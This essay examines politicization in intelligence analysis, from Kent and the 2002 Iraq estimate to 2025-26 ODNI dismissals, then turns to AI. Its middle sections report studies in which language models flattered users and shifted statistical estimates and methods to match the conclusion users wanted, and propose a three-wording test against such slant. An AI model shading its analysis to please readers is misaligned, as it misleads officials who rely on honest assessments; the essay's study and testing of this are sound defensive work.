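Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had spent about a year running Latin American research at the CIA and its predecessor, reviewed the book and thought it misunderstood the purpose of intelligence. He said it treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to planners. Kendall argued that leaders want to change the future, so instead of predicting that Charles de Gaulle would take power in six months, an analyst should identify what would decide whether he did and how outsiders could influence it. That requires knowing what one's own government might do, a subject that intelligence reports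 avoided as a domestic matter.

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, pushed the agency toward Kendall's view. He complained that its analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and he wanted each assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy. Experienced analysts on a course that Davis taught resisted by invoking Kent's later views. Kent had warned a colleague that analysts who spend time with officials "begin to serve power rather than truth".

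*Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis 2003) describes the notes from Kent's lectures in the early 1970s, in which he suggested that how close analysts should be to officials depends on the task. Kent thought warnings often failed because the two sides were too distant, so officials distrusted the analysts' motives. He thought judgements about an adversary's intentions failed because the two sides were too close, so they settled on the same view and then neither took new evidence seriously enough.

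His best example was the September 1962 estimate, which judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were found, Kent asked four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had believed at the time, and all four admitted that they had agreed with the estimate. Nobody had needed to pressure the analysts, and the experts' agreement with them removed a check on their reasoning.

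### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, as the United States prepared for war, its intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. The estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

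Two official inquiries looked for political pressure and reported none. Staff interviewed more than 200 people for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, or that the vice president's visits to the CIA had been attempts to do so. The *Case Study* in the presidential WMD Commission's report reached the same conclusion. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization agreed, using a definition that also covered analysts who shade a judgement to please officials without being asked.

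The commission added that officials may question analysts hard, even when they dislike the conclusion or hope to find support for a policy. Davis's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* likewise calls such criticism normal. Asking "How do you know?" can improve an assessment, but an official who asks "Are you sure you want to write that?" is probably making a threat.

The commission blamed poor evidence and poor analysis. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so analysts reasonably suspected that it was doing so again. Their suspicion grew until they required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for rockets, most agencies took this as a cover story, although the tubes matched ones it had used in rockets before. Almost everything the agencies had on mobile biological laboratories came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had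 made it up.

The commission's own evidence makes it harder to separate error from pressure. An Energy Department analyst said that there had been no political pressure to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but also that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny it. In the CIA's weapons unit, the pressure to conform came from inside the agency. Analysts there described managers who rewarded work that fitted the consensus. After the invasion, one analyst concluded that Curveball was a fabricator and another pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. Both told the commission that they had to leave the unit.

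Some critics rejected the inquiries' main finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that Democrats on the Senate committee saw ample evidence that officials had intimidated analysts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) took a middle position, arguing that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* objected that the commission never examined whether officials had misrepresented the intelligence they received.

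The inquiries also relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their judgements. This is a good way to find bullying but a poor way to find indirect politicization, because an analyst who leaned towards the expected answer without noticing would sincerely deny it. The evidence supports a finding that nobody ordered the wrong answer, but it can't show how much the approaching war influenced what analysts were willing to believe.

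The drafting of a public version made the case look even stronger. Three days after the classified estimate, the government published a shorter paper for the public. It left out the words "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several judgements into statements of fact, and it omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. Officials had asked for the public paper in May 2002, months before senators requested the classified estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, treats this order of events as evidence of politicization.

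The officer in charge told the Senate committee that he had asked his staff to avoid "we" only for style, because the paper might appear without a named author. If he was right, a style rule that seemed harmless made the agencies sound far more certain than they were.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the dispute over politicization was about who should lead the National Intelligence Council, the group within ODNI that writes joint assessments. The council had found in a memo that Venezuela's government was not coordinating with the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted statements the Trump administration had used to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants. A week after a declassified version of the memo came out, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to AP's *Gabbard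 fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025).

The government said it was removing politicization. Gabbard's office said the two people she fired had opposed the president, but it gave no examples, according to Lakeland Today's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). They said bringing the council directly under ODNI's roof would prevent further politicization. Critics quoted in Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* thought Gabbard's campaign against leaks was driving out people the agencies needed.

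The timing is consistent with punishment for an unwelcome finding but does not prove it. Still, neither of the government's reasons amounts to a claim that the memo was wrong. An analyst who dislikes a president can be right about a gang, so showing that an assessment is slanted requires comparing it with the evidence.

A second round of removals began in June 2026, when Gabbard left and Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no background in national security, became acting director. President Trump had told him to shrink the office. Within days Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. By July the office had lost about 200 people since the start of June. About 20 of them were from the National Intelligence Council, including the senior officers for Russia,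 China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

Supporters of the cuts, such as Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the office had grown far beyond its original purpose. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, reported that Pulte had consulted career officials and that the six people fired were Gabbard's own appointees, so the firings do not look like a purge of dissenting analysts. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees warned that large cuts would endanger the office's work. Even when a government has good reasons to shrink such an office, it may end up with fewer people willing to contradict it.

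The most direct evidence about the assessments themselves comes from a Reuters investigation, which NDTV published in November 2026 as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. Two former officials and one current official said some analysts now avoid writing anything that conflicts with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation, but they did not say on which topics. Officials also said the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the council, while a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process.

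The accounts of three unnamed people are weak evidence that analysts have changed what they write. But they are consistent with the argument in Curlee's (2026) *What They Want to Hear* that the dismissals have taught analysts to keep quiet. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, lost a White House post in 2025 and is a critic of the administration. Palmer (2026) reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has begun to undo some of his predecessors' changes. He is also asking some of the removed staff to come back, according to Lynch in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*.

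### Whether a machine is freer of pressure

A language model can learn to give people the answer they want, even though it has no career to protect. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

*Intelligence Without Integrity*, the February 2026 study, tested whether a user's wishes could change the result of an analysis as well as the tone of an answer. The researchers invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in the correct answer by making prices rise 7% to 10% after the merger in three of the six departments and leaving the other three unaffected, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. A competent analyst who pooled all the departments and months would find a rise of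 about 2%.

The researchers gave the data to fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each of which could run its own statistical programs. In some requests, they asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Other requests began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". They repeated each request 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, which cost more to run. They then did the same with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 answers in all.

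They measured accuracy by how far a model's estimates for each department fell from the true figures when the request was neutral. To measure how much a model yielded, they used a simple ratio:

yielding = (N − P) / N

N is the model's average estimate after the neutral request, and P is its average after the request to show no rise. If a model estimates a rise of 2% after the neutral request and 0.5% after the other, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that asking for no rise reduced the estimate by three-quarters. The ratio is zero if the two estimates are the same.

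The most accurate models were often the ones that changed their estimates most to suit the user. Those that shrank their estimates sharply when the user wanted no price rise included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, then among the strongest available. When the user wanted a price rise, estimates generally went up. Some models also changed their statistical methods to suit the request. The resulting slant is hard to spot because each method may look defensible on its own. The shop version showed the same pattern.

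One possible explanation is that a capable model can analyse the data in more ways and is better at inferring what its user wants. This doesn't make a weak model the safer choice. Some weak models may give consistent estimates only because they fail to detect the hint, and those estimates can still be wrong.

"I want to show" is also more than a hint, and could reasonably be taken as a request to argue one side, as a lawyer would. The researchers reply that a helpful model could present the results sympathetically without altering the numbers. That is the right standard for an assessment, because the official who reads it may never see the request. But the experiment provides little evidence about subtler cues, such as the reader's job title. It also covered only one statistical problem, which had a known answer, and the developers have since released stronger models, which they may have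 trained to resist such requests.

Other recent research suggests that users will not complain about flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and put more trust in the model that gave them. The experiments dealt with personal quarrels, but officials have just as much reason to enjoy agreement. If an agency chooses its AI system by how satisfied readers are, it may end up with the most agreeable one.

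People can also slant a machine's answer without meaning to. Officers who already favour a conclusion, as in the Birmingham police case, will naturally ask for evidence that supports it. Anyone can also repeat a question until they get an answer they like. A human analyst asked the same question ten times will realize what the minister wants and may object, but a model will answer each time as if it were the first. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being reassuring, the chance of getting at least one reassuring answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The minister can then circulate only that answer.

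### A test with three wordings

Anyone with access to a model can measure how easily it yields to a reader's expectations. The tester gives the model the same evidence and question several times, changing only what the prompt says about the reader. One version does not mention the reader's expectations, another says the reader expects to hear that an attack is coming, and a third says the reader expects to hear that none is coming. Each run should start in a fresh session so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.

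Suppose the question is whether country A will attack country B in the next month, and the average answers are as follows.

| Wording | Average answer | Odds | Effect of the hint on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35% | 0.54 | None |
| Reader expects an attack | 55% | 1.22 | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| Reader expects no attack | 20% | 0.25 | Divided by 2.2 |

The spread is 55 minus 20, or 35 percentage points. The last column shows that the model treated a remark about the reader's expectations as evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 2, when the ratio should have been 1. An embassy that closes when the risk passes 40% would close after one wording and stay open after the other two, although nothing had changed in country A.

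Each wording needs more than one run because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If individual answers typically differ from their average by 10 points, the average of 20 runs will typically be off by about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 20). Chance could explain a spread of 3 points between such averages, but not plausibly one of 35.

The hint must contain no information about the danger. "The defence minister thinks an attack is coming" is a poor choice, because the minister may have seen evidence that a sensible analyst would take into account. "The reader hopes to be told that an attack is unlikely" is better. The neutral version must not assume that A has a plan to attack.

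Averaging the three answers doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which hints the tester chose. Here it is about 37%, close to the neutral answer, but different hints could have moved it further away. A spread of zero doesn't prove that a model is good either, since a program that always answered 35% would also have no spread. The tester should therefore also change the evidence, for example by removing the report that A's field hospitals are stocking blood, and check that the answer falls.

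If a model fails, an agency can keep it from seeing what the reader wants. One session receives the evidence and a neutrally worded question, and produces the probability. A second session receives that probability along with the official's options and explains what follows for each, but cannot change the probability. This keeps the estimate separate from policy, as Kent wanted, while still making the analysis relevant to the official's decision, as Kendall wanted. The arrangement would be very hard to reproduce with people, since an agency cannot make an analyst forget what a minister has said.

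The separation does not correct for bias in the files that the first session reads. If analysts have spent two years avoiding a subject, or collectors have looked only where officials told them to, the evidence will already favor what officials wanted to hear. The model may then give the same slanted answer to all three wordings and pass the test.

### Who builds and configures the model

A model's developer and the agency that uses it can influence its assessments before any official asks a question. The developer decides how to train the model. The agency writes the standing instructions the model receives at the start of every session and chooses which documents it can search.

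A standing instruction such as "avoid alarmist language" may sound like good style advice, as did the advice to avoid "we" in the public paper on Iraq. A manager's preference used to reach one analyst at a time, and some analysts argued, whereas a standing instruction affects every assessment written that day. But an inspector can read the instruction, unlike a disapproving look in a meeting. An agency can run the three-wording test before and after each change to the instructions. It can also compare the answers to the neutral wording, because a new instruction may lower every probability by the same amount and leave the spread unchanged.

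Developers can change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. If an agency's model received a similar update, the agency might notice only that officials seemed happier with its assessments.

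The fear of deliberate influence has reached the American courts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said.

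The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and it is not evidence that Anthropic slanted an assessment. But the government's argument applies to any supplier that can alter a model after delivery. The government can also influence suppliers. A company that has watched a competitor lose government business has a commercial reason to offer models that do not annoy the government, even if no analyst or official asks for them.

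An agency can limit a supplier's influence by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and testing each update before accepting it. These steps don't remove a slant the model already learned in training, so the agency should also ask models from other suppliers the same neutral question and investigate large differences. It should write its own hints for the three-wording test and keep them secret from the supplier, because a developer could train a model to ignore known hints.

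## Dividing the work between analysts and machines

An agency that has tested its model for slant still has to decide what its analysts should do. The usual answer, that machines do the routine work and people check it, works only if people notice the machine's mistakes and have time to look for them. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Four views of the analyst's job

CIA leaders want machines to write drafts while people keep the important decisions. Deputy director Michael Ellis gave that assurance in the speech that disclosed the agency's machine-written report, according to The Decoder. He also expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, Defense One reported. The best argument for moving quickly is that analysts already receive more than they can read, so waiting has risks too. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts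 AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes director John Ratcliffe as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist".

The boundary between the analyst's work and the machine's keeps moving, which weakens this position. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from about 2020 by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that AI sort and summarize reports so that analysts had more time to think and write. Six years later, the CIA plans to have AI help draft the key judgements. An analyst who approves a drafted judgement still decides something, but less than one who starts from the evidence.

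Others think that adding AI to the existing process is too timid. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without radical change American intelligence could become obsolete before it notices. Intelligence agencies no longer have satellite imagery to themselves. Schlickenmaier had pointed out in *Transforming Intelligence Production Through Lean Start-up Methods* (2023) that commercial imagery led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine.

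Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, want to replace the traditional sequence of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination with teams of people and AI systems that do all four at once. At first, AI would automate repetitive tasks while people verified its output. Later it would become a collaborator, and eventually it would monitor world events and develop strategies while people concentrated on oversight and final decisions. The teams could act within their mission without seeking approval for each decision. The article argues that agencies that refuse to change risk falling behind more adaptable adversaries.

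The strongest part of this case is about delay. According to a June 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources or for a manager to approve the text. Faster drafting only adds to the work waiting for review. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished document with a searchable record of the whole analysis, including the alternative hypotheses. That would at least give reviewers more information.

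*Emergent Intelligence* proposes such teams but reports no trial of them. It also calls for them to shape what adversaries do. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that this risks blurring the line between analysis and advocacy. Willmoore Kendall wanted analysts to show officials what they could influence, but these teams would do some of the influencing themselves. A team that has spent months trying to deter an attack has a motive to believe it is succeeding, which makes it a poor judge of whether the attack is still coming.

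The case for firm limits on generative AI is that it affects a judgement long before anyone reviews it. If a model supplies the background on a border dispute, its summary will include some explanations and leave out others, which the analyst may never think of. People who want limits therefore ask agencies to separate the machine's contribution from the analyst's, record the prompts and keep human dissent in the process. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues more generally in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

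Martin describes intelligence as work that officials delegate. This description can also cover machines, because an analyst who gives part of that work to a machine is delegating it again.

One practical test for delegating a task is whether people know how well the machine performs it and can find out when it fails. Counting vehicles in satellite images passes easily, because people can recount a sample. Judging whether a leader will order an invasion does not pass, because invasions are too rare to give the machine much of a track record. This test seems more useful than assigning routine work to machines and important work to people, since some important tasks are easy to check and some routine ones are not.

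### Whether machines can think

Some people who favour limits say that AI cannot think. They argue that a language model can rearrange patterns from its training text but cannot produce new knowledge, and that a model will give the same account if asked. That account is poor evidence, because a model learns how to describe itself from its training.

AI systems can produce new knowledge. According to Astral Codex Ten, by September 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which required a proof that nobody had published. In the *Before the Action* tests, which are closer to intelligence work, the best models proposed hypotheses that ranked above those in experts' own documents. An agency can divide the work without settling the philosophical question of whether this involves understanding or experience like a person's.

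The claim that machines cannot reason may also lead reviewers to look for the wrong faults. Reviewers who believe it will expect nonsense, but current models are more likely to make a plausible guess, stick to their first hypothesis or favour the conclusion the reader wants. Human analysts do this too. The main difficulty for warning is that nobody can check a judgement about a general's intentions until the general acts, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

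### How readily people follow bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

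People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice. The chance was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. The researchers think this is because people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI and miss its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make analysts more trusting of AI, unless it also showed them realistic examples of the mistakes AI makes.

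However, changing an answer was often sensible. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, especially one the researchers described as extensively tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The paper's text and tables give different rates, but in both the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in training. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7%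 and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. But the cadets also got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning about AI from that of being good at recognizing aircraft.

In the easier rounds, participants could catch bad advice by checking the aircraft against a guide. Members of the public still followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of the trials that the researchers examined. People can also reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

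As machines improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch, because an analyst who has read 200 sound drafts in a row expects the next one to be sound too. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

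In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If performance follows a bell curve, that puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

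In the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but when AI was better, adding people made the result worse. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, because an agency may not know beforehand which is better, and a combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the analyst alone. The experiments predate current models, which outperform people at many more tasks.

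Simple arithmetic shows how review can do harm. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no judgements right. A reviewer corrects half of the 100 mistakes, a gain of 50, but also changes some correct answers to wrong ones. If she spoils more than 50 of the 900 correct answers, or about 5.6%, the agency would have been more accurate without her. In general, review improves accuracy only if

x / y > a / (1 − a)

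A reviewer improves on the machine's accuracy only if she corrects more of its answers than she makes wrong. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the share of its wrong answers that she corrects must be more than nine times the share of its right answers that she makes wrong. If it is right 98% of the time, the first share must be more than 49 times the second, so a reviewer who corrects half the mistakes must make fewer than about 1% of the right answers wrong.

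The formula counts all mistakes equally, although some are more serious than others. A reviewer who catches one missed invasion and causes three needless embassy evacuations has lowered the machine's accuracy, but she has probably done more good than harm.

Averaging an analyst's probability with the machine's is often safer than letting one overrule the other. Suppose the machine's average Brier score is 0.10 and the analyst's is 0.16, where lower is better, and neither tends to forecast too high or too low overall. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the average of their forecasts scores about 0.12, worse than the machine alone. If the correlation is 0.5, it scores about 0.097, slightly better than the machine. A less accurate analyst can therefore improve the forecast by making different mistakes from the machine's, which is less likely if the analyst reads the machine's answer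 first.

How people use a model may also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 had one of four language models. Each person entered their own forecast. Some people, called "automators", adopted the model's answer with little added reasoning. "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The main finding was that people's own abilities predicted how well they forecast with AI, but the models' benchmark scores did not.

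If that holds for intelligence analysts, buying a better model will help less than an agency might hope. But 14 teams are very few for comparing four models. Participants also developed their own working styles, which correlated with ability, so the study cannot show that a weak forecaster would improve by working like a cyborg.

People can also make a model perform worse with the instructions they write for it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested different instructions on models that are now old. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only one instruction had a clear effect, and it made the forecasts less accurate. It came from superforecasters, who told the models to reason with odds ratios. An agency should test even an expert's instructions before using them in every session.

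### How much people can check

Suppose an agency's models write 2,000 assessments a day and each takes 45 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 1,500 hours a day, or 250 people working six hours each. Since assessments arrive every day of the year and a person works about 220 days, the agency would need about 415 reviewers.

If only 200 reviewers are on duty, they can check 1,600 assessments a day, and the backlog grows by 400 a day. After five days the backlog is 2,000, so a new assessment waits a day and a quarter for review. A tactical warning would be useless by the time anyone read it. Reviewers could take urgent assessments first, but then they might never reach the others. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that intelligence is now limited by what agencies can prioritize, interpret and act on in time, rather than by what they can collect.

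A second model can save time by comparing each claim with its source. If that cut the human work to 15 minutes per assessment, about 83 people could check all 2,000. The saving would be smaller for judgements than for facts, and the second model might miss the same things as the first. The agency should also ask whether it needs 2,000 assessments, since no official could read so many.

### Choosing what to check

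The table compares four ways of using reviewers' time. It assumes that 4% of the assessments, or 80 a day, contain a serious mistake, that these mistakes are spread evenly, and that a reviewer finds three-quarters of those in the assessments she checks. An analyst who judges the evidence before seeing the machine's answer needs 90 minutes instead of 45.

| Method | Checked per day | Hours | Reviewers | Serious mistakes found |
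|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 2,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 60 |
| Random 10% | 200 | 150 | 25 | 6 |
| Highest-stakes 10% | 200 | 150 | 25 | 6 |
| Analyst judges first, highest-stakes 2% | 40 | 60 | 10 | 1 or 2 |

Checking every assessment finds the most mistakes by far, if reviewers stay alert. Each reviewer would read eight assessments a day and come across a serious mistake about once every three days. If the routine made reviewers so inattentive that they found only a quarter of the mistakes, the agency would catch 20 a day for the same 1,500 hours of work. Managers can measure the share that reviewers catch by planting known mistakes in some drafts, provided they remove those mistakes before the drafts go any further.

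Random sampling misses 74 of the 80 mistakes, so it does little to protect the reader of any particular assessment. It is more useful for measuring overall quality, because in 20 days the reviewers would check 4,000 assessments and could estimate the rate of detectable mistakes to within about half a percentage point. They would soon notice a large drop in quality after a supplier changed its model.

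In this example, reviewing by stakes finds no more mistakes than random sampling, but it finds them where they could do most harm. For this to work, the agency should rank each assessment by the harm that would follow if it were wrong. Judgements about whether a neighbour is preparing to attack would then all come near the top. If the agency ranks assessments by how alarming they sound, nobody will check a mistaken reassurance. Israel's assessment on 5 October 1973 that war was a "low probability" might have come near the bottom of such a list.

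When the analyst judges first, she reads the evidence, writes down a probability and her reasons, and only then opens the machine's assessment. If the two probabilities differ widely, she can check whether one assessment left out a report or the two rest on different assumptions. Doing this for all 2,000 assessments would take 500 people, so analysts have to reserve it for the few where a second opinion is most useful.

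Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that independent verification can reduce automation bias. But in both aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned a correct answer. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't measure how much judging first helped. As a further safeguard, the agency can keep the analyst's first answer and, if she changes it, ask her to name the evidence that changed her mind.

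In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, gives another reason for independent human judgement. He points out that if spies use AI tools to choose meeting places, a rival security service can use the same tools to predict their choices. He proposes including "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment". The argument also applies to warning. A government planning a surprise attack could describe its cover story to a commercial model and revise it until the model classified the troop movements as an exercise. Testing the story on a particular analyst would be much harder.

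An agency could combine the methods. Analysts might make their own judgments first on the 40 assessments with the highest stakes, review the next 160 as usual and check a random 100 of the remaining 1,800. This would take 255 hours of work a day, or about 43 people. The other 1,700 assessments would go out unchecked. The June essay in The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

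### Keeping the skill to disagree

An analyst can give a useful second opinion on an assessment only if she could have written it herself. Junior analysts have traditionally learned to write assessments by drafting routine summaries and having a senior colleague criticize them in detail. If a model drafts the summaries and the senior colleague corrects them, the work is faster but the junior analyst learns much less.

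Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced analysts about how they make decisions. They argue that designers of AI systems need to understand how analysts gain expertise, so that the systems do not get in the way. Direct evidence that analysts are losing skill is scarce, but Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment gives a hint of why skill matters. For each extra practice question they got right, participants were about one percentage point less likely to change an answer after AI advice.

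The skills worth preserving are those the agency would need if the machine were mistaken or unavailable. An analyst who no longer compiles tables by hand has lost little, provided she can tell when a table is wrong. The machine could become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to Defense One, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Ellis said the CIA was looking to use several suppliers. That helps if one of them drops out, but not if a cyberattack cuts analysts off from all of them.

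Junior analysts could preserve these skills by writing two assessments a week without AI and then comparing them with the machine's. Each analyst would have about 90 a year to discuss with a senior colleague. The agency could score any forecasts in them, which would also show whether unaided judgement was getting worse from one year's recruits to the next. If each assessment takes three hours, the two would take about a day a week. Some of that time would produce useful work if the juniors helped with the 40 cases that analysts judge first.

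AI can also help with the teaching. In the 2026 forecasting experiment, a separate group of 30 people worked with a "Socratic" model that did not give them answers. A similar assistant could prompt a junior analyst to consider which report would change her mind, or what a military exercise would look like in images from the same satellite, and leave the conclusion to her.

Agencies need to keep hiring juniors to replace the reviewers who leave, even if machines can already do most of the juniors' current work. The combined scheme needs 43 reviewers on duty every day, or about 71 on the staff. If one in ten leaves each year and a replacement takes five years to train, the agency needs about 35 people in training at any time.

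## Delivering the warning to the official

A correct assessment can still fail as a warning. The official may never read it, may misunderstand it, may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing. Months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence got the main judgement right and told almost everyone, but several of the governments most affected did not believe it.

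### What Washington and London said

In April 2021 Russia moved large numbers of troops towards the Ukrainian border. Most later went home, but The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence saw some troops and equipment stay behind, which would make a second mobilization quicker. By October American officials were telling President Biden that a major attack was likely. They then began to warn other governments, and soon the public.

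| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| Early November 2021 | CIA director William Burns goes to Moscow to tell the Russians that Washington knows about their plans |
| Early December | Officials tell reporters that at least 70,000 Russian troops are near the border, and that Russia could have up to 175,000 ready early in 2022 |
| January 2022 | The United States accuses Russian intelligence of recruiting Ukrainians to take over the government, and Britain issues a similar statement |
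| 17 February | Secretary of State Antony Blinken tells the UN Security Council to expect an attack within days, with Kyiv among the targets |
| 18 February | Biden says he is convinced that Vladimir Putin has decided to invade |

CIA directors normally travel in secret, but the White House deliberately publicized Burns's visit before Russia invaded on 24 February, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). An official explained that the administration wanted to warn the Russians in public as well as in private.

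The warnings contained mistakes. Biden told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, but no attack came that day. American analysts also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and a senior Ukrainian official recalled hearing that Russia would conquer Ukraine in four to five days. This second mistake mattered more, because officials who expect a country to collapse within a week have good reason to evacuate their embassy but little reason to send the country weapons.

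American officials also said for months that Putin had not yet made a final decision. This was honest, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an invasion was unlikely. Grabo pointed out that once troops are in position, the order to attack can come just a few hours before the attack itself. An official who waits for proof of a decision may therefore receive it too late to act.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

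Hardly anyone disputed that the Russian troops were there, but people disagreed about Putin's intentions, which The Intercept reported were much harder to determine. One German official said that Germany had the same intelligence as the United States and Britain but interpreted it differently.

General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but they assumed that Putin had made the same calculation, an error analysts call mirror-imaging.

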